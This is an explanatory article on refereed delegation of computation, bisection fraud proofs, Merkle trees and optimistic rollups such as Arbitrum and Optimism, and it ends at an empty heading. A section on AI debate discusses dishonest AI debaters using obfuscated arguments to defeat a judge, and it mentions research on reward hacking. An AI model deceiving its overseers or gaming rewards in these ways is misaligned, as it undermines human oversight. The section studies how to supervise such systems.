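# Refereed Delegation of Computation, Bisection Fraud Proofs and What They Show About AI Debate

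## Settling a disagreement without redoing the work

Refereed delegation of computation lets someone with little computing power get a correct answer from powerful computers that may be faulty or dishonest. A client sends the same job to two or more servers. If their answers agree, the client accepts the answer. If they disagree, the client acts as referee and makes the servers narrow their disagreement until it is small enough to check directly. The idea comes from theoretical computer science. Some blockchains now rely on it to protect their users' money, and since 2018 researchers in AI safety have hoped that a similar method would let people supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than their supervisors.

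In the simplest case, two parties give opposite answers to a question, and a referee must decide between them with far less work than answering the question would take. The referee cannot tell in advance whom to believe, but may assume that at least one party is honest, meaning that it follows the prescribed protocol and argues for the true answer. If all the answers agree, they must be right, because one of them came from an honest party. Without this assumption the referee has no protection, because two dishonest parties can agree on a false answer or stage a dispute between two false ones.

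The referee could settle the disagreement by rerunning the computation, but anyone able to do that had little reason to delegate it. A majority vote takes less work but needs an honest majority. Two servers that disagree will tie, and in a group of ten, six that share a bug or an owner can outvote four that got the answer right. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a method that needs only one honest server. The client finds the correct answer however many other servers lie, and the number of rounds of questioning grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length. Another approach uses a single server, which attaches a mathematical proof that its answer is right. In 2011, Canetti and colleagues knew of no such scheme that was both general and practical. Some blockchains use these proofs today, although producing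 one still takes far more computation than running the program.

### States, steps and traces

Narrowing a dispute requires a computation that can be divided into pieces. The state of a computation is everything it needs to continue from a given moment. On a real computer, that means the contents of memory and of the processor's registers. For a program that adds up the squares of 1, 2 and 3, the state is a pair of numbers, the next number to square and the total so far. The starting state is (1, 0).

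A step is one application of the fixed rule that turns a state into the next state. Here the rule is to square the first number, add the result to the total, and raise the first number by one. The program stops when the first number reaches 4. The trace is the full sequence of states from start to result. Suppose that one party reports a total of 14, the other reports 15, and both write out their traces:

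| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest party | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 5) | (4, 14) |
| Dishonest party | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 6) | (4, 15) |

The dishonest party errs at step 2, where it gives 1 + 4 as 6. Its step 3 is correct arithmetic, since 6 + 9 is 15, so a referee who checked only the last step of the false trace would find no error. The referee needs to check a step whose starting state both parties accept and whose result they dispute. Such a step must exist because the two traces start in the same state and end in different ones. Here it is step 2, which starts from (2, 1) and takes one small sum to check. In a trace of a billion steps, the parties can find such a step by binary search with about thirty questions.

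All of this assumes that the computation is deterministic, meaning that the same state always leads to the same next state. If the program made random choices, two honest parties could report different totals even if neither made a mistake.

### Hashes and Merkle trees

A real state may fill gigabytes, so a weak referee would struggle to read one, let alone compare a billion of them. Hash functions solve this problem. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The referee relies on collision resistance, which *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (Alamgir, Nejati and Bright, 2024) describes as the infeasibility of finding two different inputs with the same hash. Such pairs exist, since there are more possible inputs than outputs, so the security depends on how hard they are to find. A state hash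 can therefore stand in for the state. If two parties report the same hash, the referee can treat their states as the same, and if the hashes differ, so do the states.

Nobody has proved that SHA-256 is collision resistant, and confidence in it rests on more than twenty years of failed attacks. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) set out to improve on earlier work, in which practical attacks had reached a simplified version with 31 of the full function's 64 rounds. AI has made this kind of confidence a more urgent concern. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and did not mention hash functions. A few days earlier, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation,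 which supports the Ethereum blockchain, had recommended the hash function Keccak-256 for the network's planned move to hash-based cryptography. *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* (Danga, 2026) reports that the Foundation wanted the function with the largest public record of attempted attacks, and that Ethereum already used Keccak-256 for its state.

A Merkle tree does for a long list what a hash does for a single item, and it lets anyone check one entry without seeing the rest. Take the four states of the honest trace above, and write H for the hash function:

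1. Hash each state: a = H(1, 0), b = H(2, 1), c = H(3, 5) and d = H(4, 14). These are the leaves of the tree.
2. Hash the leaves in pairs: e = H(a, b) and f = H(c, d).
3. Hash that pair: r = H(e, f). This last value is the root.

The party sends the referee only the root, r. Later the referee asks for the third state, and the party replies with (3, 5) and two hashes, d and e. The referee computes c from the state, f from c and d, and then a value from e and f that should equal r. If it does, (3, 5) is the third entry in the list that the party committed to. To substitute (3, 6), the party would need other inputs that still lead to r, which means finding a collision. A list of four needs two accompanying hashes, and each doubling of the list adds one more, so a list of a billion entries needs only thirty.

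Merkle trees are useful here in two ways. A tree over the cells of a computer's memory has a root that can serve as part of the state hash, and the referee can then check the content of one cell without loading the others. A tree over all the state hashes of a trace gives a history commitment, a single short value that fixes every intermediate claim in advance. A commitment doesn't guarantee that its contents are true, so the party that claims 15 can still build a valid tree over its false trace, but it cannot then change that trace in response to the referee's questions.

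### Debate between AI systems

Every step in these computations follows an exact rule, but most of what people would like to ask an advanced AI system has no such rule behind it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses this second kind of question. It starts from the problem that, when AI is trained on human judgments, some answers are too complicated for a person to judge. One could train a second system to point out flaws in an answer, but a reported flaw may also be too hard to judge, or may have a flaw of its own, and so on. The paper proposes turning this regress into a game.

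Two AI agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each agent to win as often as it can. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns.

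Neither agent lists everything that bears on the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single path through it. An agent needs to expose only one flaw in the opponent's case to win, and an agent that switches to another line of argument loses. The hope is that if both play well, the path they take is good evidence about the whole tree. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical matter.

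Irving and colleagues draw theoretical support for debate from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm (roughly, one that stays fast as its inputs grow) and give the debaters unlimited computing power. On its own, this judge can solve problems in the class P. If it checks a solution supplied by one agent, it can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify once found. With a debate of polynomial length and optimal play, it reaches PSPACE, which includes every problem solvable with polynomial memory, however long the solution takes. One of their examples is a larger version of the dispute over the sum of squares. Alice states the result of a simulation after n steps and after n/2, Bob says which half contains the lie, and they keep halving until they disagree about a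 single step. Irving and colleagues present these results as analogies and do not expect trainable systems to solve all of PSPACE.

They expect the same narrowing to work for arguments in words. Suppose Alice says a proof thousands of pages long first goes wrong at a lemma on page 1729, and Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem. The judge has never seen this mathematics, so the debaters continue until they are arguing about a single inference, such as this one: the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, and therefore the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still tell whether the last claim follows from the other three.

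The one experiment in the 2018 paper used no language. The debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and the judge, an image classifier, did not. Each debater claimed a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and they took turns revealing single pixels, six in all. They could not lie about a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading ones. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. In debate, the honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. With four pixels the gap was wider, 85.2% against 59.7%. Committing the liar to one answer made a large difference, much as a history commitment does for a trace. However, the experiment favors debate because nobody can contest a revealed pixel, while most statements in an argument are open to dispute.

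Debate also differs from refereed delegation in where the honest party comes from. The client of two servers assumes that one of them is honest. In debate no one assigns an agent the true side, and both may argue for the same answer. Honesty is supposed to emerge from training, because it wins. (The digit experiment fixed one player as honest in order to test whether honesty does win.)

The format has changed little since 2018. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) still has two debaters alternating arguments before a human, who judges whether the transcript proves the answer. Researchers have also begun to train models with debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies reward hacking, which means earning high scores without doing the task well, in models that learn from the feedback of other AI models. It leaves for future work the "fuzzy" tasks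 that can't be checked automatically, where debate would be most useful.

In 2020, a group that had been running debates between people reported a serious problem, which Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments in *Debate update*. These are arguments for a false conclusion that are so long, and contain so few flawed steps, that neither debater can find a flaw with feasible effort. The honest debater can say only that some step must be wrong, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument, so the judge has no good way to tell the two cases apart. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls this a major obstacle for the theory of debate.

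### Three questions about a flaw

A referee can fail to catch a false claim because the argument for it contains no flaw, because the honest party can't find the flaw, or because the referee doesn't recognise the flaw when shown it. It helps to consider these reasons separately.

In the sum of squares, there must be a flaw to find because the rule allows only one next state. There is no such guarantee for arguments from evidence. Irving and colleagues raise the case of an argument that combines several weak pieces of evidence into a strong one. Each piece may be fair on its own, and the only mistake may be in how strongly they support the conclusion together. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent has a specific claim to attack when that confidence is too high.

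Finding a flaw can take a lot of work even when the honest party is sure that one exists. A three-step trace is easy to read through, but in a long argument a debater may have excellent grounds for knowing that the conclusion is false and still have no better way to find the flaw than checking line by line. Similarly, one can know that a large number is composite without knowing its factors. The PSPACE result does not address this difficulty because it assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power.

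A referee can recognize the right answer to a single step of arithmetic by doing the sum, but a human judge comes to a debate with opinions. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge accepts, Bob may lose even with the right reply. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for what judges believed beforehand to separate the effect of the debate from what they already knew. Human judges corrected themselves, while AI judges weaker than the debaters did not, and the judges who started out least confident gained the most.

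## Two servers and one weak client

For deterministic programs, the protocol of Canetti and colleagues rules out all three failures. A false result always implies a false step, the client can find such a step with a few questions, and it detects the error by executing the step itself. They describe the protocol for Turing machines, the abstract computers of complexity theory. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, restate it for a machine closer to a real one, whose state is a long row of numbered memory cells, including the registers. The state hash is the root of a Merkle tree over those cells.

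### From two answers to one step

Two servers, A and B, receive the same program and the same input, so they begin from the same state, whose hash the client knows. The client also sets a limit of t steps. If the program halts sooner, its last state simply repeats, which gives the two traces the same length even when the servers disagree about when the program stopped. The client, acting as referee, then proceeds as follows:

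1. It asks each server for the hash of the final state. If the two hashes match, it accepts them, and either server can then prove the output with a Merkle proof against the agreed hash.
2. If they differ, the client marks the two ends of the dispute. The left end is the start, where the servers agree, and the right end is step t, where they do not.
3. It asks both servers for the state hash at the midpoint. If the answers match, the midpoint becomes the new left end. If they differ, it becomes the new right end.
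4. It repeats this until the two ends are one step apart. Both servers now accept one state hash, N, and claim different hashes for the state that comes next.
5. It asks A for a one-step proof, which contains the memory cells that this step reads or changes, each with a Merkle proof against N.
6. It executes the step on those cells and computes the hash of the resulting state. If this equals the hash that A claimed, A wins. Otherwise B wins.

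A small computation illustrates the search. Each step multiplies x by 3, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by 101. Starting from 1, the honest server runs sixteen steps and gets 4, 13, 40, 20, 61, 83, 48, 44, 32, 97, 90, 69, 6, 19, 58 and finally 74. The other server writes 91 instead of 90 at step 11. It calculates correctly from there, through 72, 15, 46 and 38, and ends at 14. The states are short enough to send without hashing.

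| Client asks about | Honest server | Dishonest server | Dispute now lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 16 | 74 | 14 | steps 0 and 16 |
| Step 8 | 44 | 44 | steps 8 and 16 |
| Step 12 | 69 | 72 | steps 8 and 12 |
| Step 10 | 97 | 97 | steps 10 and 12 |
| Step 11 | 90 | 91 | steps 10 and 11 |

Both servers accept 97 at step 10. The client computes 3 × 97 + 1 = 292, which leaves a remainder of 90 when divided by 101, so the honest server wins. The client has made four midpoint queries and computed one step instead of sixteen. The saving is modest here, but a run of 32 steps would need only one more query.

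In each round, the honest server looked up a value in its own trace and reported it. The client compared the two reports to decide where to search next, which takes no understanding of the program. The honest server never saw the other server's trace, and it could have gone through the whole dispute without knowing which step was wrong or why. So an honest server doesn't need to find or understand the lie, as long as it has done the computation it was hired to do.

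### Why a changing story does not help

The dishonest server in the example reported from a fixed false trace. It could instead make up its answers as it goes, but this would only let it choose which false step it has to defend. Suppose it has claimed 14 as the result and, as the search closes in on step 11, gives the true value, 69, for step 12. The servers now agree at step 12, so the search moves to the last four steps. If the dishonest server keeps telling the truth, it reports 19 at step 14 and 58 at step 15. It must then defend the claim that 58 leads to 14, when 3 × 58 + 1 leaves a remainder of 74. If it lies at step 14 or 15 instead, the search ends on an earlier false step.

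The proof for the general case uses an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the search. Here, the invariant is that the servers have reported the same hash at the left end and different hashes at the right end. This holds at the start because they share a starting state and dispute the final one. When the client queries the midpoint, it becomes the new left end if the servers' answers match and the new right end if they differ, so the invariant still holds. Each query halves the distance between the ends, so they are one step apart after about log₂ t queries.

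Now suppose one server is honest, so everything it reported is true. The hash at the left end is then true, because both servers reported it. At the right end, the honest server's hash is true and the other server's is false. If A is honest, its one-step proof passes the check. If A is dishonest, it must prove a step from the true hash N to a false hash. The rule allows only one next state, so A would have to pass off false cell contents as part of N, which requires a hash collision. A's proof therefore fails, and B wins.

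The argument holds however the dishonest server picks its answers. It may read every reply from the honest server before sending its own, and its reports need not fit any possible trace. The search finds one step that the dishonest server cannot defend, which might not be the first error or the most serious one but is enough to reject that server's result.

In the last move, the client checks only A's proof, and B can win without submitting anything. This is safe only because one of the two servers is honest.

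### Executing a step without the memory

The client in the example could hold the whole state in memory. A real state may have billions of cells, but a single machine instruction accesses only a few of them. The one-step proof, which Nehab and Teixeira call an access log, lists these accesses in order. Each entry gives the type of access (read or write), the cell's address, its value before the access, and the neighbouring hashes that make up the cell's Merkle proof.

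The client runs its own implementation of the machine's instructions, so it knows which cell should be read or written next, and it rejects the log if an entry has the wrong address or type. For a read, it uses the Merkle proof to check the stated value against the current state hash. For a write, it checks the old value in the same way, then substitutes the new value and recomputes the root. It can reuse the neighbouring hashes from the proof because nothing else in memory has changed. The new root becomes the current state hash for the next entry. After the last entry, the client has the hash of the next state without having held the whole state.

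An instruction might, for example, add the number in cell 5 to the number in cell 2. The machine reads its program counter (the register that holds the address of the next instruction), the instruction itself, cell 5 and cell 2. It then writes the sum into cell 2 and advances the program counter, which makes six accesses in total. In a memory of about a billion cells, each access comes with thirty hashes of 32 bytes, so the hashes in the whole log take up less than six kilobytes.

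### What a dispute costs

If s is the size of the memory and k is the work of handling one hash, the client's total work is of order k log t + k log s. The first term covers the search, which takes log t rounds, with each server sending one hash per round. The second covers the final step, which involves a fixed number of memory accesses and log s hashes for each. For a trillion steps, the search takes 40 rounds and the servers send 80 hashes, or about 2.5 kilobytes. Including the access log from the previous example, the client handles less than nine kilobytes to settle the dispute.

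The servers do more work. When they agree, each has run the program once and hashed its final state, which takes order t + ks work. A dispute raises this to order t + ks log t, because they must also hash the entire memory at every midpoint. To avoid rerunning the program from the start for each query, a server keeps a copy of the state at the left end of the disputed interval and runs forward from there. The first midpoint takes t/2 steps to reach, the next at most t/4, then t/8, so a dispute adds fewer steps than one more run of the program would. The repeated hashing can take more work than that extra run if the program has a large memory and a short running time.

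The parties can also save rounds by sending more data in each. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) does this in TrueBit, a design for moving heavy computations off the Ethereum blockchain. One party posts c state hashes, evenly spaced over the disputed stretch, and the other names the first that differs from its own. A search over t steps then takes log t / log c rounds. With c set to 16, a trillion steps need ten rounds instead of forty, but the first party posts 160 hashes in total.

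Some computations have a structure that lets the referee settle a dispute in even fewer rounds. In an example from Teutsch and Reitwießner, one party claims to have multiplied two large matrices. Each entry of the result is a sum of n products. The challenger picks an entry that it says is wrong and posts the running totals that lead to its own value for that entry. To defend itself, the first party must point to a running total that does not follow from the one before, and the referee checks that step with one multiplication and one addition. The dispute takes two rounds for matrices of any size, but the list of running totals grows in proportion to n.

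Teutsch and Reitwießner caution that a dispute can add so much work for the parties that it is infeasible even when the task itself is feasible. Few challengers would bother to start a dispute that would outlast a human lifetime. In their protocol, the parties begin by compiling a table of the machine's full state at every time step, which takes far more storage than keeping a single copy of the state at the left end of the disputed interval.

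### Quin, a version for Windows programs

A Turing machine is easy to stop after exactly m steps, but an ordinary compiled program is not built to stop at a chosen step and report its entire memory. Canetti and colleagues adapted their protocol to x86, the instruction set of most desktop computers, and wrote a prototype called Quin that applies it to Windows executables. Their paper cites several tools for inserting extra code into compiled programs, which can be used to count instructions and stop at a chosen one. It also cites an x86 emulator written in Python. Such an emulator lets a client execute a single instruction without running the program. Canetti and colleagues tested Quin with several parameter settings on live cloud servers, judged it practical and efficient for both sides, and released the source code.

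More recent software for the same protocol gives an idea of how long the servers' work takes. Nehab and Teixeira used the Cartesi Machine, an emulator of a RISC-V processor that can run Linux, to calculate the electricity bills of 100 households. The job took 10.2 billion instructions, far more than a blockchain could execute directly. It ran in 109 seconds on one processor core, and in 250 seconds when the machine also recorded a state hash about every 17 million steps, so an ordinary server can handle the hashing for a job of this size. The run produced roughly 600 hashes, and bisection over it would need 34 rounds.

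### Games between players with unlimited power

In 1988, Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz introduced the refereed game, in which a weak referee judges between two strong opponents. Kol and Raz (2014) describe the set-up in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*. An efficient verifier exchanges private messages with two provers of unlimited computing power, one arguing that the answer is yes and the other that it is no. Whichever prover is right follows the protocol.

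In 1997 Feige and Kilian showed that with a single round of questions, such a verifier can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class that the debate model of Irving and colleagues reaches with many turns. With a polynomial number of rounds, it can settle everything in EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. Private messages matter here because they let the verifier question one prover without the other knowing what it asked, whereas in debate each agent hears whatever the other tells the judge.

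These theorems describe what the right strategy can achieve if somebody is able to play it. For a problem that takes exponential time, the honest prover may need exponential time too, and no cloud provider can do that much computation. Canetti and colleagues made the honest side's work practical. Their honest server runs the client's program, keeps some copies and computes some hashes. A server can therefore defend any program it can run, as long as it can handle the added hashing.

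The hash-based protocol lacks Feige and Kilian's protection against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power. Such a prover could break it by finding collisions. The protocol is computationally sound, meaning that it holds against cheats whose computing power is limited. Accepting this limit is a good trade for a client hiring real servers. According to Nehab and Teixeira, collision-resistant hash functions also removed the need for the private channels of earlier protocols. A short hash commits a server to its entire state, so the server gains nothing by listening to the other one's answers. *Refereed Learning* (2025), which takes the two-prover model into machine learning, calls the resulting protocols simpler and significantly more efficient than those for a single untrusted prover.

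### One round of questions for shallow circuits

Forty rounds is few compared with a trillion steps, but in each round the client has to wait for both servers. *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) shows that for some computations the client can ask all its questions at once. This method uses polynomials instead of bisection and needs no cryptographic assumption.

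The one-round protocol works for certain circuits, which are fixed networks of simple gates that each combine two bits. The circuits must be shallow, where a circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates from input to output. For example, a circuit can add a million numbers in about twenty layers of additions by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, so it is shallow even though it has many gates. The circuits must also have a pattern regular enough for a program with very little memory to describe them. The client then doesn't have to read the whole circuit, which could take as long as evaluating it.

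Polynomials help because they make a small difference between two strings show up at almost every point. For example, the two-bit strings 10 and 11 can each be encoded as a straight line whose value at z = 0 is the first bit and whose value at z = 1 is the second. The string 10 gives the line 1 − z, and 11 gives the constant 1. Modulo 101, z has 101 possible values, and the lines agree only at z = 0. A client that compares the strings at one random bit misses the difference half the time, but if it compares the lines at one random point, it misses the difference only once in 101 times. Longer strings need polynomials in several variables, chosen to keep the degree low. Kol and Raz use this encoding, called the low-degree extension, for the circuit's input.

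In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum built a protocol on such encodings for a client with a single prover. It starts from the claimed output and works down through the circuit, each time replacing a claim about one layer with a claim about a random point in the encoding of the layer below. The last claim is about the input, and the client can check it alone in almost linear time. The prover must commit to each answer before it learns the next random point, since otherwise it could tailor false answers to that point. Each layer therefore needs its own rounds, so the number of rounds grows with the depth of the circuit.

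With a second server, the client can send all its questions together instead of waiting for answers, because neither server sees what it asked the other and it can compare their answers. The protocol by Canetti and colleagues extends techniques from Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum and from Feige and Kilian. Its guarantee is statistical, so a dishonest server has a small chance of fooling the client and cannot raise that chance with more computing power. Every one-round protocol known at the time for a single server was only computationally sound.

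Kol and Raz independently found a similar one-round protocol and generalised it to any number of rounds. For a circuit of depth d and r rounds, the communication is the r-th root of d multiplied by a power of the logarithm of the circuit's size. At a depth of a million, the root is a million for one round, a thousand for two, a hundred for three and ten for six. The single-prover protocol of 2008 needed both rounds and communication in proportion to d. In Kol and Raz's protocol, the client must evaluate the encoding of the input at only one random point.

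Bisection is more general than the polynomial method. A long program in which each step depends on the one before usually becomes a very deep circuit, where the polynomial method loses much of its advantage. The polynomial method also requires every gate to be expressed as an exact algebraic formula, which excludes any step that relies on a person's judgment. Bisection requires only that the client can execute a step and always gets the same result. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the journal article in which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum brought the two methods together, therefore offers hash-based bisection for any efficiently computable function and the polynomial method only for shallow circuits.

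### What the client has to assume

Making computation deterministic on a real computer takes some care. If a program reads the clock, or its parallel threads finish in a different order each time, two honest servers can produce different traces. Bisection would then lead the client to the step where the traces diverged, and the client would reject the result of a server that had done nothing wrong. The Cartesi Machine avoids this by starting from a fully specified initial state and running in isolation from outside sources of randomness, so the same initial state produces the same trace on any host.

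Collision resistance protects the last move from a server that tries to swap in a false starting state. Teutsch and Reitwießner point out that accidental collisions would become likely in a large enough computation. With 256-bit hashes, that would take about 2^128 states, far beyond any real program. The servers could remove the risk by sending full states instead of hashes, but the method would lose the efficiency that makes it attractive.

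The remaining assumption is that one of the two servers is honest. *Specular* (2022), a design for running blockchain transactions more cheaply, describes the servers as non-colluding. In the hash-based protocol, this adds nothing to the honesty assumption, because a server that follows the protocol does not collude. An honest server must also do the work and answer on time. In TrueBit, a party that misses a deadline loses immediately, even if its result was correct. With more than two servers, the number of disputes can grow.

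A client that rents machines from two unrelated companies can reasonably expect at least one of them to do the job properly. Teutsch and Reitwießner think this expectation is unrealistic in a large public network, where anyone can take part anonymously and nobody has a reason to spend computing time checking other people's results for free. Their system, TrueBit, therefore pays for checking. It forces a party to submit a wrong result on average once in a thousand tasks and rewards whoever reports it, so that checkers have errors to find.

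## Optimistic rollups, where a blockchain is the referee

In TrueBit, a blockchain replaces the client as referee. A blockchain is a public ledger that thousands of computers keep in identical copies. Ethereum's ledger also holds smart contracts, which are programs that can receive and pay out money. Every participating computer repeats every operation of every contract, so nobody has to trust any one of them, but each operation is slow and expensive. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated in 2017 that Bitcoin and Ethereum could process no more than a typical smartphone, although the two networks arguably had more computing power behind them than any earlier system.

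Giving the chain more work would also make it less reliable. At the time, miners, the computers that added new blocks, raced each other for a reward and earned nothing for checking one another's blocks. If checking took long, they had to either fall behind or skip it and risk building on an invalid block. Teutsch and Reitwießner blame this dilemma for a split in July 2015 that briefly disrupted Bitcoin. People can therefore trust a blockchain only with small computations, which is enough for a referee that executes a single step.

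An optimistic rollup is a second chain built on this idea. Its operators execute users' transactions on ordinary servers, then post the transactions to Ethereum along with a claim about the resulting state. Ethereum doesn't check the claim, which stands unless someone disputes it within the challenge period. A contract on Ethereum holds users' deposits and pays withdrawals according to the last accepted state, so a thief could withdraw everything if a false state were accepted. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) puts the value in the three leading optimistic rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, at over $30 billion in February 2025.

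### From TrueBit to Arbitrum

Teutsch and Reitwießner arrived at the core of their dispute procedure independently, but they credit it to Canetti and colleagues. Their judge is the whole community of Ethereum miners, who execute the disputed step using code that was on the chain before the dispute began. Teutsch and Reitwießner expected disputes to be rare because the loser pays a heavy penalty.

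*Arbitrum* (Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to individual smart contracts. Each contract runs on a virtual machine, a processor simulated in software, and the contract's creator names a set of managers who run it on their own computers. If all the managers sign the same result, the blockchain accepts it at once. If only one signs, the result waits while the others decide whether to challenge it. If one does, the two managers settle the challenge by bisection, and the one who made the claim must supply the one-step proof.

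A challenger might collude with a dishonest manager and lose on purpose, so that a false result appears confirmed. Kalodner and colleagues guard against this by discarding a challenged result even if its defender wins. The defender can submit it again, which gives an honest manager another chance to object.

They also designed the virtual machine so that one-step proofs would not grow with the size of the memory. The machine stored data in bundles of up to eight values, which could themselves be bundles. Each instruction touched only the top of the resulting tree of hashes, so its proof stayed below a small fixed size. But a program that needed a large memory had to build one out of bundles and spend many instructions on each access.

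By 2020 the company Offchain Labs had built what Felten, in *Arbitrum 2.0*, called the first working rollup for general smart contracts. For a long time, only approved validators (those who post or challenge claims about the rollup's state) could take part in its disputes. In February 2025, a new procedure called BoLD opened disputes to everyone, according to The Block's *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD protocol on mainnet for 'permissionless validation'* (2025).

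### One Arbitrum dispute, level by level

Arbitrum groups transactions into blocks and posts them to Ethereum in batches. In an example from Arbitrum's *BoLD*, Alice and Bob agree on the state of the chain after batch 5 but not after batch 10. Suppose that Bob is honest. The dispute then runs as follows:

1. Alice posts a claim that contains the hash of the latest block, the batch it corresponds to, and a history commitment to every block since the last claim. She backs it with a deposit. If nobody objects within 6.4 days, anyone can confirm the claim.
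2. Bob has run the same transactions and got a different result, so he posts a rival claim. The two sides then bisect their history commitments until they disagree about a single block.
3. Both sides now commit to states inside that block, at intervals of about 8.4 million instructions. Arbitrum calls each interval a big step. The sides bisect again until they disagree about one big step.
4. They commit to the state after every instruction within that big step, and bisect down to a single instruction.
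5. Bob submits a one-step proof. A contract on Ethereum executes the instruction and confirms that his starting state leads to his next state.

| Level | Distance between neighbouring states | Maximum number of intervals | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | One block | 2^26 (about 67 million) | 26 |
| Big step | 2^23 instructions | 2^19 (524,288) | 19 |
| Small step | One instruction | 2^23 (about 8.4 million) | 23 |

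At most 68 halvings are enough for a history of up to 2^68 instructions, or about 300 billion billion.

The levels exist because a single block can take up to 2^42 instructions to process. At 32 bytes each, the state hashes for that block would fill about 140 terabytes. (Arbitrum gives a figure of 4.35 terabytes, which would leave about one byte per hash.) The Arbitrum Foundation explains that validators therefore commit only to the state after each block, and commit to the states within a block only when a dispute reaches it. Alice's first commitment therefore doesn't bind her to any account of what happened inside a block. She can invent one once she knows which block is in dispute, but as in the two-server protocol, this only lets her choose which false step to defend.

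After the one-step proof, Bob must still wait for a timer before he wins. Every claim about a stretch of history has a timer that runs while no rival claim contests it. Alice's side has no moves left, so time builds up on Bob's side until his original claim has been credited with a full challenge period. A validator who stops answering loses in the same way. According to Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD*, a dispute can take up to two challenge periods, plus a small allowance for computation and a two-day grace period in which a Security Council can intervene. The total is about fifteen days, whereas the 6.4-day window is the wait for a claim that nobody contests.

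Most of that time protects against censorship. An attacker who kept Bob's transactions off Ethereum until Bob's time ran out would win without answering him. Teutsch and Reitwießner assumed that nobody would censor individual transactions. Kalodner and colleagues assumed that an honest manager's moves would arrive on time, and a long challenge period makes that assumption more likely to hold. Arbitrum describes a week as the longest that an adversary could hold up Ethereum before its community stepped in.

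### Optimism and its single MIPS instruction

Optimism also looks for the first disputed block and then for a disputed instruction within it, but its players post one state hash at a time instead of committing to a whole history in advance. Anyone can attack the latest hash, which moves the search earlier, or defend it, which moves the search later. L2BEAT, a site that assesses rollups, gives the game's maximum depth as 73 moves.

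The program that computes Optimism's state is ordinary Go code. A compiler translates it into instructions for MIPS, a simple processor design, and a virtual machine called Cannon runs them. According to Optimism's *Protocol Upgrade #7*, a contract on Ethereum contains a version of Cannon that executes the one disputed MIPS instruction. A program called op-challenger watches for invalid claims and automatically plays the honest side of the game.

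Arbitrum has also replaced its custom machine with a standard instruction set. It now compiles its Go code to WebAssembly, a format first made for running programs in web browsers. In both systems, the disputed program is compiled from code much like what the rollup's computers run every day, but the compiler must now be correct too. Arbitrum states that the protocol is sound only if the machine on Ethereum and the compiled program behave identically. Optimism's engineers trust the Go compiler to produce valid MIPS programs, and they set aside audit findings about invalid ones.

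### Keeping clocks and outside data out

Two honest validators produce the same trace only if they start from the same inputs. In the 2018 design by Kalodner and colleagues, the blockchain keeps a hash of all the messages sent to a contract, so anyone can check a step that reads a message against that hash. A contract that needs the time receives an earliest and a latest possible time, written into the claim under dispute, instead of reading a clock.

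In Arbitrum today, an operator called the sequencer orders transactions and posts them to Ethereum in batches. Each claim refers to specific batches. Validators can disagree about the result of the transactions, but the transactions themselves are on the public record. If the sequencer leaves out a message sent through Ethereum, anyone can force it in after a delay.

Optimism's program requests outside data by its hash, through a preimage oracle. The data must match the hash, so neither side can give the program false data. Some cryptographic operations would take very many MIPS instructions but are built into Ethereum, so Cannon has Ethereum run them and reads the results through the oracle.

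This shortcut works only if the operation fits into one Ethereum transaction. Optimism's *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities* describes two ways in which it might not. First, the operation that works out who signed a message ignores surplus input, so an attacker could attach a huge amount of meaningless data. The rollup would process the transaction without trouble, but submitting the same data to Ethereum for the proof could exceed the limit there. Second, an Ethereum upgrade called Fusaka capped the size of a single transaction, so operations that used to fit might no longer do so. This second flaw affected only test networks. In both cases, an honest validator could lose a dispute despite having the right answer, because the proof was too large for Ethereum to check.

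Memory is limited too. In 2024 Cannon had about 1.1 gigabytes, never freed any of it during a run, and ran out on a test network. The engineers shortened one of the program's time limits from 200 blocks to 50, which left more memory available.

### What auditors found

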